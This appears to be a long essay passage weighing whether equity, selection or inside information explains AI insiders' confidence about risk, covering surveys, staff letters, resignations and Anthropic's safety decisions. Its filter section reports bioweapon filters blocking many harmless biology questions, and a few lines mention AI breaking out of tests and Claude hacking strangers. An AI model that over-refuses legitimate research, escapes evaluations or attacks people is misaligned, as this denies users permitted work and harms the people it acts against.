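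Bond ratings allow a similar test, because Standard & Poor's changed who paid it. Until 1974 it charged investors for its ratings, while its rival Moody's was already charging the companies that issued the bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, by John Xuefeng Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012), compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying. After it began to charge issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit.

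Ratings alone can't show whether the analysts believed them. An agency could have told its staff to be generous, which would be a business decision rather than self-deception. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong instead inferred beliefs from the personal home purchases and sales of mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities in the years before the 2008 crash. Managers who knew that house prices were about to collapse should have sold their own houses or put off buying. On average, the managers did neither, and some groups bought more housing than before.

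These managers resemble AI insiders. They were well paid and highly skilled, they knew their products better than outsiders did, and they worked among people who made a living from the same assumption. They were also wrong about something that cost them their own money, which makes the cynical explanation that they all knew and kept quiet hard to defend for the group as a whole. The study doesn't show that their pay caused the mistake, since many people with no connection to the mortgage business were just as optimistic.

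### Loyalty without money

Researchers who compare types of psychotherapy rarely stand to get rich from the result, but many have trained in one method, taught it and built their reputation on it. Psychologists call this attachment researcher allegiance. In 1999 Lester Luborsky and colleagues reviewed 29 comparisons of therapies and found a correlation of 0.85 between the researchers' allegiance and the outcome, which means the researchers' preference strongly predicted which therapy did better.

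Later work found a weaker link. Thomas Munder and colleagues (2013) combined 30 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of other studies, and found an average correlation of about 0.26 between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and their results. This means allegiance accounts for around 7 percent of the variation in results. Some of the link may not reflect bias, because a researcher may favour a therapy that worked in earlier trials, or may train therapists better in the method she knows best.

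Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) ruled out those explanations by hiring the experts themselves. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to read the files of the same offenders and score how dangerous each one was. The researchers randomly assigned the experts to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence, and paid both groups the same fee. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them gave higher scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a typical prosecution expert scores an offender higher than about 80 percent of defence experts do.

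The gap was wider on a test that calls for personal judgment, such as whether the offender lacks remorse, than on one that mostly counts facts, such as previous convictions. Kunda's account would predict this. The result also suggests that an AI company's staff are most reliable when they count facts and least reliable when they make personal judgments. Loyalty has little room to affect an evaluator's report of how often a model completed a hacking task, but more room to affect her decision about whether that rate is acceptable. When staff judge whether their work reduces risk, they have no list of facts to count.

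### Other explanations

People can respond differently to the same evidence without any bias, because they start from different beliefs. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised this objection to much of the research on political bias in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). In a typical study, Democrats and Republicans read the same report, and each group finds it more convincing when it supports their party. Researchers usually infer that people want their party to be right, but the two groups also have different information and trust different sources. It is reasonable for people to be more suspicious of a report that contradicts much of what they already know.

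The same applies to an Anthropic researcher who dismisses a blog post claiming that her company's safety work is for show. She may be protecting her self-image, or she may have watched that work delay a launch. An observer who knows only that insiders reject criticism more often than outsiders do can't tell which explanation is right.

This objection is strong against comparisons between groups that people chose to join. It is much weaker against the experiments with mock lawsuits, company valuations and offenders' files, because the researchers assigned people to sides at random, so the two groups began with the same beliefs on average. Spamann points out that if two groups read the same material but make systematically different predictions, at least one group must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer.

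Because sides were assigned at random, the results show that taking a side biased these people, but not that wanting to win did. Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" for this reason. He cites research in which the bias persisted after people had given up their role and had no motive left. They may have spent their time thinking of arguments for one side and found those arguments easier to remember. The judgment is biased either way, so the cause hardly matters to a listener, but it does matter to anyone designing a remedy. Taking away an insider's shares could reduce a bias that comes from wanting to be rich, but not one that comes from thinking at work every day about why the company should exist.

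A 2024 replication by David Vaidis and colleagues, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories, has also weakened part of the evidence for Kunda's theory. She relied partly on experiments in which people wrote essays against their own opinions and then moved towards what they had written. They seemed to do so only if they had felt free to refuse, and Kunda took this to mean that they were protecting their view of themselves. In the replication, essay writers who had a choice moved no further than those who had none. Both groups did end up closer to the position they had argued for than people who wrote on a neutral subject, so making the argument seems to have been enough to shift their opinions.

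Some apparent bias also disappears when people are paid to answer correctly. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) asked Americans factual questions with political implications, such as whether unemployment had risen under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers cut the difference between Democrats and Republicans by more than half, and paying people to admit that they didn't know cut it further. Many had evidently been showing support for their party rather than saying what they believed. AI staff may likewise say some things in public to support their company, particularly when a rival is listening.

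However, payment didn't bring the agents in the valuation experiments into agreement. The amounts were small in both cases, so a more likely explanation for the difference is that many of the partisans knew the answer, or knew that they didn't, and only needed a reason to say so, whereas the agents believed their own figures. Kunda also reports that asking people for accuracy helps only when they have a better way of thinking available, and that telling them they will have to justify a judgment reduces some errors only if they are told before they see the evidence. Nobody can pay an insider for being right about whether her work reduces risk, because nobody will ever know if she was.

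### Whether $40 million biases more than $20

The experiments suggest that bias can arise with very little at stake and doesn't grow in proportion to the stake, so a doctor given a free sandwich may be biased and an employee with $40 million in shares may not be beyond help. Moore and colleagues paid some agents a flat $9 and paid others more if their client got a good price. The flat-fee agents were biased towards their client even though they had nothing to gain from it. Performance pay made no significant difference to the agents' private estimates.

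That result says little about large sums, because the agents on performance pay gained only 50 cents for each $1 million change in the price. The experiment was also small, with nine or ten agents for each combination of side and payment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. (The third experiment tested friendship in the same way, by letting some agents chat with their clients beforehand, and found no significant effect of that either.)

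In field studies, larger stakes do seem to go with more bias. DeJong and colleagues found that doctors who accepted more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed more of the promoted drugs, although doctors who were already enthusiastic about the drugs may also have been offered better meals. Standard & Poor's gave its most generous ratings where it expected the highest fees. But neither study covers anything like the range from a month's salary to a fortune, and neither separates what people believed from what they were willing to do.

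Much of the disagreement about stake size may arise because stakes affect beliefs and actions differently. A person's private belief can move only as far as the available arguments allow, so beyond some point more money won't change it. Her willingness to act against that belief has no such limit. Someone who would resign over a danger if resigning cost her $100,000 might keep quiet if it cost her $12 million, even though her opinion of the danger was the same. On this view, a small holding could cause most of the bias in an insider's judgment, while a large one mainly affects whether she says what she thinks.

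In that case, an insider who sold half her shares would become braver but not much more objective. Adam Scholl proposes paying evaluators entirely in cash, but they would still be working for one side, as the forensic experts were.

High stakes can also make people more careful. Benjamin Enke and colleagues (2023) tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, some of whom could earn more than a month's income for correctly answering problems that people usually get wrong. Those students took 40 percent longer to answer but did only slightly better, if at all. Their errors were ordinary mistakes of reasoning, not wishful thinking, but the result suggests that insiders won't judge the risk of extinction well just because their own lives depend on it.

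### What carries over to an AI company

AI insiders' judgment about whether their work reduces risk has most of the features that made bias worse in these studies. The question is vague, there is a lot of detail to pick from, and insiders see much of the evidence after they have taken a side. The studies of psychotherapists and forensic experts show that taking a side can bias judgment even without a financial reward. The studies of auditors and mortgage managers show that training and experience don't prevent such mistakes, so AI researchers are unlikely to be exempt.

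The earlier example used an invented figure of 70 percent for how often insiders call a harmful company helpful. One could replace it with an estimate based on Spamann's classes, where taking a side moved students' predictions by at least 15 percentage points on average, if the students playing justices count as neutral. Adding 15 points to the 20 percent assumed for a disinterested judge gives 35 percent. If insiders called a harmful company helpful only 35 percent of the time, hearing an insider call a company helpful would raise a listener's confidence in that claim from 50 percent to 73 percent, instead of to 58 percent.

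But Spamann randomly assigned his students to their sides, while insiders chose theirs. Random assignment makes an experiment convincing because it removes selection, so a laboratory figure for bias leaves out selection's effect, which was enough on its own to produce 90 percent agreement in the earlier hiring example. Field studies of professionals measure selection and bias together, without separating them.

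The students had also held their opinions for less than an hour, whereas an insider may have held hers for five years, among friends who share it. The one class in Spamann's study that learned its roles five days in advance showed no more bias than the others, so the effect may level off quickly, but five days without shares or friendships is a poor guide to a career. Insiders also face pressures in the other direction that the students did not. Strangers criticise their employer every day, some of their closest friends may think they should quit, and many insiders are afraid of what they are building.

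Most of the experiments had a right answer or a respectable substitute, such as a judge's award or a panel of professors, so the researchers could tell that the buyers' agents' estimates were $4.2 million too low. There is no such panel for judging whether AI insiders' work reduces risk, and the outsiders who might serve as one disagree among themselves. Without one, a gap between insiders and critics shows only that at least one side is wrong, as it did with Spamann's two groups of students.

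There is also no known way to convert these effects, such as a third more favourable drug trials or an $8 million disagreement about the price of a company, into percentage points of extinction risk. Whether a bias reverses the verdict on an AI company depends on how closely balanced the company's good and bad effects are. A bias just large enough to make a company that adds 1 point of risk look beneficial would not do the same for one that adds 10.

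## What AI company staff have believed, signed and given up

Nobody has measured how large this bias is in AI company staff, but some of them have answered surveys, signed letters or resigned. Their record bears on three explanations for insiders' confidence that their work reduces risk. If stakes bias their judgment, an employee should become more confident that her company reduces risk as her shares gain value. If inside information convinces her, an outsider who sees the same information should come to agree. If selection explains her confidence, she already had it when she applied for the job.

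| What to check | If stakes bias insiders | If information convinces them | If selection explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' views before they join | Like other researchers' | Like other researchers' | Already favour the company |
| An outsider without shares gets full access | Still disagrees | Comes to agree | Still disagrees |
| An employee's shares multiply in value | She grows more confident | No change | No change |

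All three could be partly true. The bottom row is also a weaker test than it looks. Even if employees with $100 million were no more confident than employees with $1 million, both groups could be biased, because people in the experiments became biased with very little at stake.

### Surveys of researchers

The largest comparison of industry and academia is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher in each sector gave a 5 percent probability that AI would cause human extinction.

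Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful than academics about the benefits of AI, but no less worried about the harms. Grace and colleagues asked people to divide 100 percent among five possible outcomes of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The median industry researcher gave 12.75 percent to an extremely good outcome and 30 percent to one that was good on balance, while the median academic gave 10 and 25 percent. The median in both groups was 15 percent for a bad outcome and 5 percent for an extremely bad one.

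This is poor evidence about frontier companies. "Industry" includes anyone with a research job at any company, and most such people hold no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, both medians could also be 5 even if many more people in one group answered 30 percent. And the question was about the danger of AI, which an employee can rate highly while still believing that her own work reduces it.

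In the same survey, answers differed more by how much respondents had thought about the extinction question than by employer. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9 percent, and those who had thought about it little gave 5 percent. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that among 111 AI experts, those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Perhaps people worry more once they learn the arguments, or perhaps worried people seek the arguments out, which would be selection again.

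Selection can make a large difference to such answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered a version of one of the 2023 questions, about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Before the event started, the audience gave an average of 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the original. The wording differed a little and more than two years had passed, but much of the gap probably came from who chooses to attend an event about AI killing everyone.

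AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, ran another in December 2024. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 percent and the average was 18 percent. Only about a tenth of those contacted took part, so here too worried people may have been more likely to reply.

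None of these surveys separates the three explanations. To do that, researchers would have to ask staff at frontier companies whether their own work reduces the risk, and find out what they thought before they joined and how much equity they hold.

### Who believed before there was money

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's first employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. In 2021 they had no product, and their shares were worth a tiny fraction of today's price. Their $20 billion fortunes came later, so the money can't have given them the idea that careful people should build AI, though it may have made them slower to drop that idea.

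This history also undermines the most obvious test of whether money matters, which is to check whether the richest employees are the most confident that their work reduces risk. The people who joined first got the cheapest options and so have the most money, but they were also the most likely to believe in the company from the start. Their early belief would explain a link between wealth and confidence as well as greed would.

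It would be better to follow the same people over time. Anthropic's value rose about eightfold between September 2025 and its flotation in November 2026, and its staff sounded more frightened of AI by the end of that period. If that sort of gain made people complacent about AI, they should have sounded calmer. However, AI had become much more capable and had broken out of several tests, which could explain their fear. An employee can also grow more afraid of AI while becoming more confident in her own company.

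Safety researchers who never joined Anthropic are a rough comparison group for its staff, since many started out with similar fears. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. So people who agreed about the danger now disagree about Anthropic, and those who work there own shares in it. But people who trusted the founders were more likely to join, and staff may have seen careful work that Adler hasn't. Adler also has a stake, as the co-founder of an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

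### Four outsiders inside Anthropic

Outsiders rarely get the same access as insiders, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got fairly close to that in 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that progress was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models.

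METR said that none of its employees held Anthropic equity at the time. Sam McCandlish, one of the founders with almost $20 billion of it, replied to the report that "Many of their conclusions match my own" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the METR team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, though people inside the companies had been describing one for some time. The outsiders moved towards the insiders' view after seeing the evidence, which is what we should expect if information had convinced the insiders.

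It is less clear how much weight this deserves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so other readers can't judge whether it is persuasive. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. Some METR staff also have close friends at AI companies. The investigators studied the speed of research, which is only one part of what Anthropic adds to the risk, so McCandlish and a METR researcher could agree exactly about the speed and still disagree about whether the world would be safer without Anthropic.

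### The letter that saved Altman's job

Letters and resignations are better evidence on that question, because the people involved had something to lose. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Monday, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned.

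At the time, OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell equity at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the figure from earlier that year. Nobody knew whether the sale would go ahead after Altman's dismissal. Shares that an employee had expected to sell for $1 million would have brought about $340,000 at the old valuation, if anyone still wanted to buy them. Threatening to leave carried little financial risk by comparison, since Microsoft had offered everyone a job and promised to match their pay.

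The signers also had good reasons unrelated to the sale, which might have led even someone with no equity to sign. The board had accused Altman of not being candid but gave staff no evidence, and its decision seemed likely to wreck the company within days. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed even though he had voted for the dismissal, and said he regretted his part in it.

One of the signers' complaints was that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission," which was to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. If OpenAI was raising the risk of catastrophe, the remark was correct. The signers cited it as evidence that the directors were unfit to oversee OpenAI, but didn't argue that it was false. They wrote as if nobody could seriously doubt that humanity was better off with the company than without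 it.

The number of signatures probably overstates how many people felt that way. That December, Business Insider reported that the letter came from long-serving staff, who had the most equity and influence, and that they had phoned colleagues late at night to urge them to sign. Some employees said they had felt pressured to sign and did not want to work for Microsoft.

### The price of criticising OpenAI

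Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Those who signed couldn't mention that they had made the promise. After Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox, Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company released most former employees from the promise.

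Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he resigned that April. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, and wanted to be able to say so. His equity was worth about $1.7 million, which he said was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He kept it in the end, but he couldn't have known that when he refused. His refusal is hard to explain unless he meant what he said, because someone with only mild complaints would have signed.

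Jacob Hilton, another researcher, faced the same choice when he left in 2023. He signed, and later said he had done so only to keep his vested equity. Anyone who counted OpenAI's public critics before May 2024 would have missed him. His case is direct evidence that money affects what insiders say, but not that it affects what they believe, because he apparently knew what he thought all along.

Staff stayed cautious after OpenAI dropped the threat. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff publicly raise concerns about risk. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names, and their jobs and unvested equity still depended on the people they might offend.

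### A thousand signatures for slowing down

The July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had far more signatures. More than 1,000 people from all the major AI companies called for a mechanism to slow AI development, according to Ghaffary in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. They were all seemingly asking for something against their own financial interests.

But each of them risked very little money by signing. Suppose the letter raised the chance of an industry-wide slowdown by five percentage points, and a slowdown would cost the employee with $40 million in shares $12 million, as in the earlier example. The letter would then cost her an expected $600,000, and her own signature, as one of a thousand, would account for about $600 of that.

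If signing put so little at risk, greed doesn't explain why most staff didn't sign. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by that autumn, so even if every signer had worked there, around four-fifths of its staff would not have signed. In 2023 more than 90 percent of OpenAI's staff signed a letter that protected the value of their equity. That contrast doesn't show that money made the difference, because the OpenAI letter circulated within one company during a crisis, while many of the people who could have signed the 2026 petition may never have seen it or may have disagreed with it.

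An employee could also sign in 2026 without doubting their own company. Someone who thinks Anthropic has to race as long as its rivals do could support a mechanism that slowed all of them, but would find it much harder to sign a letter asking Anthropic to stop first. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far the race is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop unilaterally.

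### What Jacob Coxon gave up

Coxon did stop his own work, resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities, and was a core contributor to OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and a week before he resigned, he switched from training models to researching how to make them safer. He had therefore tried the two usual remedies for an insider with doubts, joining a more careful company and doing more useful work there, but neither got rid of what he called a "feeling of impending doom."

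Kokotajlo risked money he had already earned, whereas Coxon left before any of his Anthropic stock vested, so he was mostly giving up pay for work he hadn't done yet. Some of the stock would have vested if he had stayed two more months. He said the money hardly affected his decision. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence of how an employee with four years of vested shares would weigh the risk of losing them.

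His OpenAI equity could have given him a reason to damage a competitor, but that motive fits poorly with what he said. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and called for limits that would have slowed both and probably lowered the value of his remaining shares.

His account of the two companies matters more to the argument than what he gave up. In the resignation thread, which Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* carries in Croatian, he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but were building the technology anyway because they trusted nobody else to do it responsibly.

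His former colleagues largely agreed with what he said about the danger. Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70 percent. Two current Anthropic employees replied to the thread in agreement, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Somebody wrote "Jacob took the group chat public" on an internal chat, and a colleague replied that this was a good thing, according to a New York Times report cited in Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return*.

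People who wanted to protect their shares by fooling themselves about the danger would not talk like this. If they are biased, the bias is most likely in their belief that they must be the ones to build AI. That belief rests on two others, that somebody will build dangerous AI whatever they do and that they will be more careful than whoever that is. Both are mostly about other companies, so nothing that happens in an Anthropic laboratory can refute them. The more frightening AI looks, the more important it seems that careful people should be in charge of it, so an employee can raise her estimate of the danger from 5 percent to 50 percent without feeling that she ought to leave.

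For the same reason, a frank estimate of the danger is weak evidence that someone is unbiased about her own role. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on video in 2026. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high" in a remark quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He said that he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. He may be right, and his claim doesn't require DeepMind as a whole to be doing good. But he would need to be right to justify staying, so the belief to examine for bias is the one about his work rather than his extinction estimate. His colleague Mary Phuong recommended that viewers be suspicious of what she said, because an AI laboratory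 pays her.

Coxon's own objection was about how sure his colleagues needed to be, more than about whether they were biased. He wrote that trying to solve alignment at speed ought to require extraordinarily high confidence that no better path exists. Suppose an insider thinks there is a 60 percent chance that her company lowers the risk by 2 points and a 40 percent chance that it raises it by 1. On average she expects it to lower the risk by 0.8 points, so she stays. Coxon could accept all of her numbers and still say that 60 percent isn't nearly enough when a mistake would harm everyone else on Earth. Part of the apparent dispute about insiders' honesty is therefore about how much confidence their work requires.

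He also made no claim of misconduct at Anthropic. He told Axios that he hadn't seen it compromise safety but feared it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew. What he knew from the inside, after only four months, was therefore mildly favourable to the company's safety work. He condemned the race, which he could see little better than an outsider could. His sacrifice is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't make him an authority on the race.

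Some staff stay without a theory of how their work reduces the risk. The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed AI researchers off the record, and Qureshi, introducing a conversation with her, writes that some of them build the technology even though they think it might kill everyone. Sun described one who considered superintelligent AI more worth preserving than people, and was more worried that humans would still be in charge. She didn't think the view was common. That researcher doesn't seem to believe his work makes humanity safer, so his shares are unlikely to be biasing him toward that belief.

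### Who leaves a record

Resignations make news, and the attention can reward the person who resigns. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, complains that many such announcements are "self-exonerating advertisements" for the leaver, or for the start-up the leaver is about to found or join. Coxon's thread had more than 165 million views, and on the day Anthropic went public he addressed a protest outside its headquarters. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project and is known for forecasting that dangerous AI will arrive soon. Both would be embarrassed to conclude that they had been wrong to worry.

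However, they could hardly have counted on fame when they resigned, and some people who leave don't seem to want any. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In his resignation letter, he warned of a "world in peril" and described constant pressure on staff to set aside what matters most. He named no incident and no rival employer, and he hoped to study poetry.

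Employees can also leave one company without rejecting the work. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products." He joined Anthropic within weeks, so he evidently still believed in doing safety research at a company that builds frontier models.

Counting these departures reveals very little about the people who stay. Suppose 10 percent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees privately think the company raises the risk, and one in 100 of them resigns publicly. There would be about five public resignations. There would also be about five if 40 percent thought so but only one in 400 of them was willing to resign publicly.

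Interviews cover a few more people, but not a representative sample. Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and acknowledged that safety teams were overrepresented. It had published 12 of its 22 interviews. Only one published interviewee, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic, and he had left because he thought AI needed real government oversight.

An anonymous survey might give better evidence of what staff believe. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, has been surveying employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and intends to publish a report. It promises not to compare the companies, so that nobody can help or hurt an employer by taking part. This should make the answers more honest, but it also means the report won't show whether Anthropic's staff, who have a far larger stake in one laboratory, see their work differently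 from DeepMind's.

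## What company leaders chose when safety cost money

An employee with doubts can complain or resign, but a company's leaders can delay a model or stop training one. When they do so even though it costs the company money, their decision is some evidence about whether money determines what the people with the largest stakes choose.

How good that evidence is depends on the sacrifice. A decision shows commitment to safety only if a company that cared solely about profit would have decided otherwise. Let c be what leaders expect a precaution to cost the business, and b what they expect it to earn or save the business, including good publicity, easier recruitment and lawsuits avoided. A company that cared only about profit would take the precaution whenever b was larger than c. So the precaution is a costly signal only if

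c − b > 0

and leaders who take it must value it, for reasons other than profit, at c − b or more.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that holding back a model loses $2 billion in sales, and that releasing it carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster costing the company $15 billion. The delay saves an expected $1.5 billion, so choosing it shows that leaders would pay at least $500 million for safety, though they would probably mention the full $2 billion. If the chance of disaster were 15 percent, the delay would save more than it cost, and even a company that cared only about profit would choose it. Outsiders seldom know the lost sales or the expected savings well enough to tell these cases apart.

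Leaders who turn down a precaution with a net cost of $5 billion value it at less than that. Sacrifices and refusals therefore set lower and upper limits on what leaders will pay for safety, but the limits are rough because some precautions provide much more safety than others.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year and asked what kind of company it was. Amodei answered at length, and thezvi published both lists.

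Four of Calvin's items were about growth: a team designing the company's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, Claude "leading" 26 percent of AI development tasks, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Two were about safety policy. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally, and had written a weaker companion policy that set no binding rules for models it uses internally. The last three were political. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic had blamed a misconfigured test, rather than the model's goals, for incidents in which Claude hacked strangers. It had commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It had also shared a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law.

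Amodei replied by listing decisions that he said had cost Anthropic a great deal. He named its support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and for other state laws; its strict filters against biological weapons; a delay in releasing its Mythos models; and his own call, in a June essay, for the government to have the power to block releases. He also cited the company's clash with the US Department of War, its support for limits on chip exports to China, its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and its long public reports on risk. thezvi's summary also includes a recent contribution of 5 percent in stock to a public benefit fund.

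Amodei called the growth items on Calvin's list ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace. He defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility and agreed that the company could have handled the three political matters better. In his view, Anthropic's sacrifices far outweigh the items on Calvin's list. But neither set of choices cancels out the other, because leaders who would give up several months of sales but never leave the race could easily make both.

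The four growth items are the least informative, because a company interested only in profit would have done all of them, and so would a careful company that believed in what Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows the others how to build AI responsibly. He says this works much better from the front, so his theory can be used to justify almost anything that keeps Anthropic there.

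Anthropic probably risked the most in its clash with the Department of War. In *AI #159*, thezvi describes a dispute over whether the department could use Claude to monitor Americans and analyse their data. The government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its removal from federal systems. Anthropic sued, claiming retaliation for protected speech, and a judge granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but its leaders couldn't have counted on that. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have given in. But refusing a particular use of their models is little evidence of whether the leaders would stop building more powerful ones.

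### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June. Until then, it gave access only to selected partners, who used the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi explains that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, so a general release would have let anyone with a credit card attack them. No known incident forced the delay. The public first heard of Mythos through a leak, as thezvi recounts in *AI #162*, so the company was already holding the model back before it could gain any publicity from doing so.

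Amodei says the delay probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months over competitors, but he put no dollar figure on it. The delay could also have saved the company a lot, because a wave of hacking traced to Claude would have been ruinous. Shortly after the June release, the White House shut down Mythos 5 and the related model Fable 5 by imposing export controls, citing a way around Fable's safeguards that Amazon had reported. In *AI #173*, thezvi considered the problem trivial because models already on sale could find the same weaknesses. If the government reacted like that to a model with safeguards, a profit-seeking company had good reason not to sell one without them and would probably have waited, though perhaps for less than four months.

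The delay also cost Anthropic sales but didn't hold back its research, since the company could still use the model internally. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that unreleased models drove the company's recent acceleration. Staff estimated that the most capable one made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but a company that gets even a fraction of that benefit can withhold a model from customers without slowing down much.

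### Filters that block biologists

Very few people who ask an AI about pathogens want to build a weapon, so a filter that misses very few dangerous requests has to block many harmless ones. Suppose one biology question in 100,000 comes from a would-be attacker, and a filter catches 99 percent of those while wrongly blocking 1 percent of the rest. It would block about 1,000 harmless questions for every dangerous one. Amodei says biologists joke about how restrictive Claude is, and that competitors advertise their models as more permissive.

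Fear of being blamed for an attack may have influenced Anthropic, but it can't be the whole explanation if competitors who would face the same blame have chosen looser filters. Rivals' behavior is often the best available guide to what a profit-seeking company would do. The comparison is imperfect here because a company known for safety has more reputation to lose, and because the account of the rivals' filters comes from Amodei. He also cites blocked attempts at misuse and worrying results from trials of how much the models could help an attacker, but no actual attack had forced the decision.

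Anthropic first deployed the filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models. The company acknowledged this in its August risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nothing suggests that Anthropic left the filters off to save money. Leaders can be willing to pay heavily for a safeguard and still fail to check that it is on, so their willingness to pay is better evidence of their intentions than of how much they reduce risk.

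### Asking for regulation

Support for regulation is harder to interpret, because a rule may hurt rivals more than it hurts the company that asks for it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Anthropic could still benefit even if they are sincere, and a law that mostly requires what the company already does would cost it little.

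The greater damage to Anthropic was political. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that House Republicans had put in Donald Trump's main tax bill, as Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* reported. Amodei also says Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Few companies seeking federal contracts would choose to irritate an administration this way, so Anthropic's support for state laws is fairly good evidence of its commitment to safety.

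The draft bill on Calvin's list counts against Anthropic. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a compromise already before Congress, and finds that Anthropic's version would override more state law and have weaker enforcement. He concludes that the company's policy team put business interests ahead of safety. Charlie Bullock, whom he quotes, was less critical. He thought the draft gave auditors better access, and that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit the government's emergency powers if a president could use them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about that after the events of February and June.

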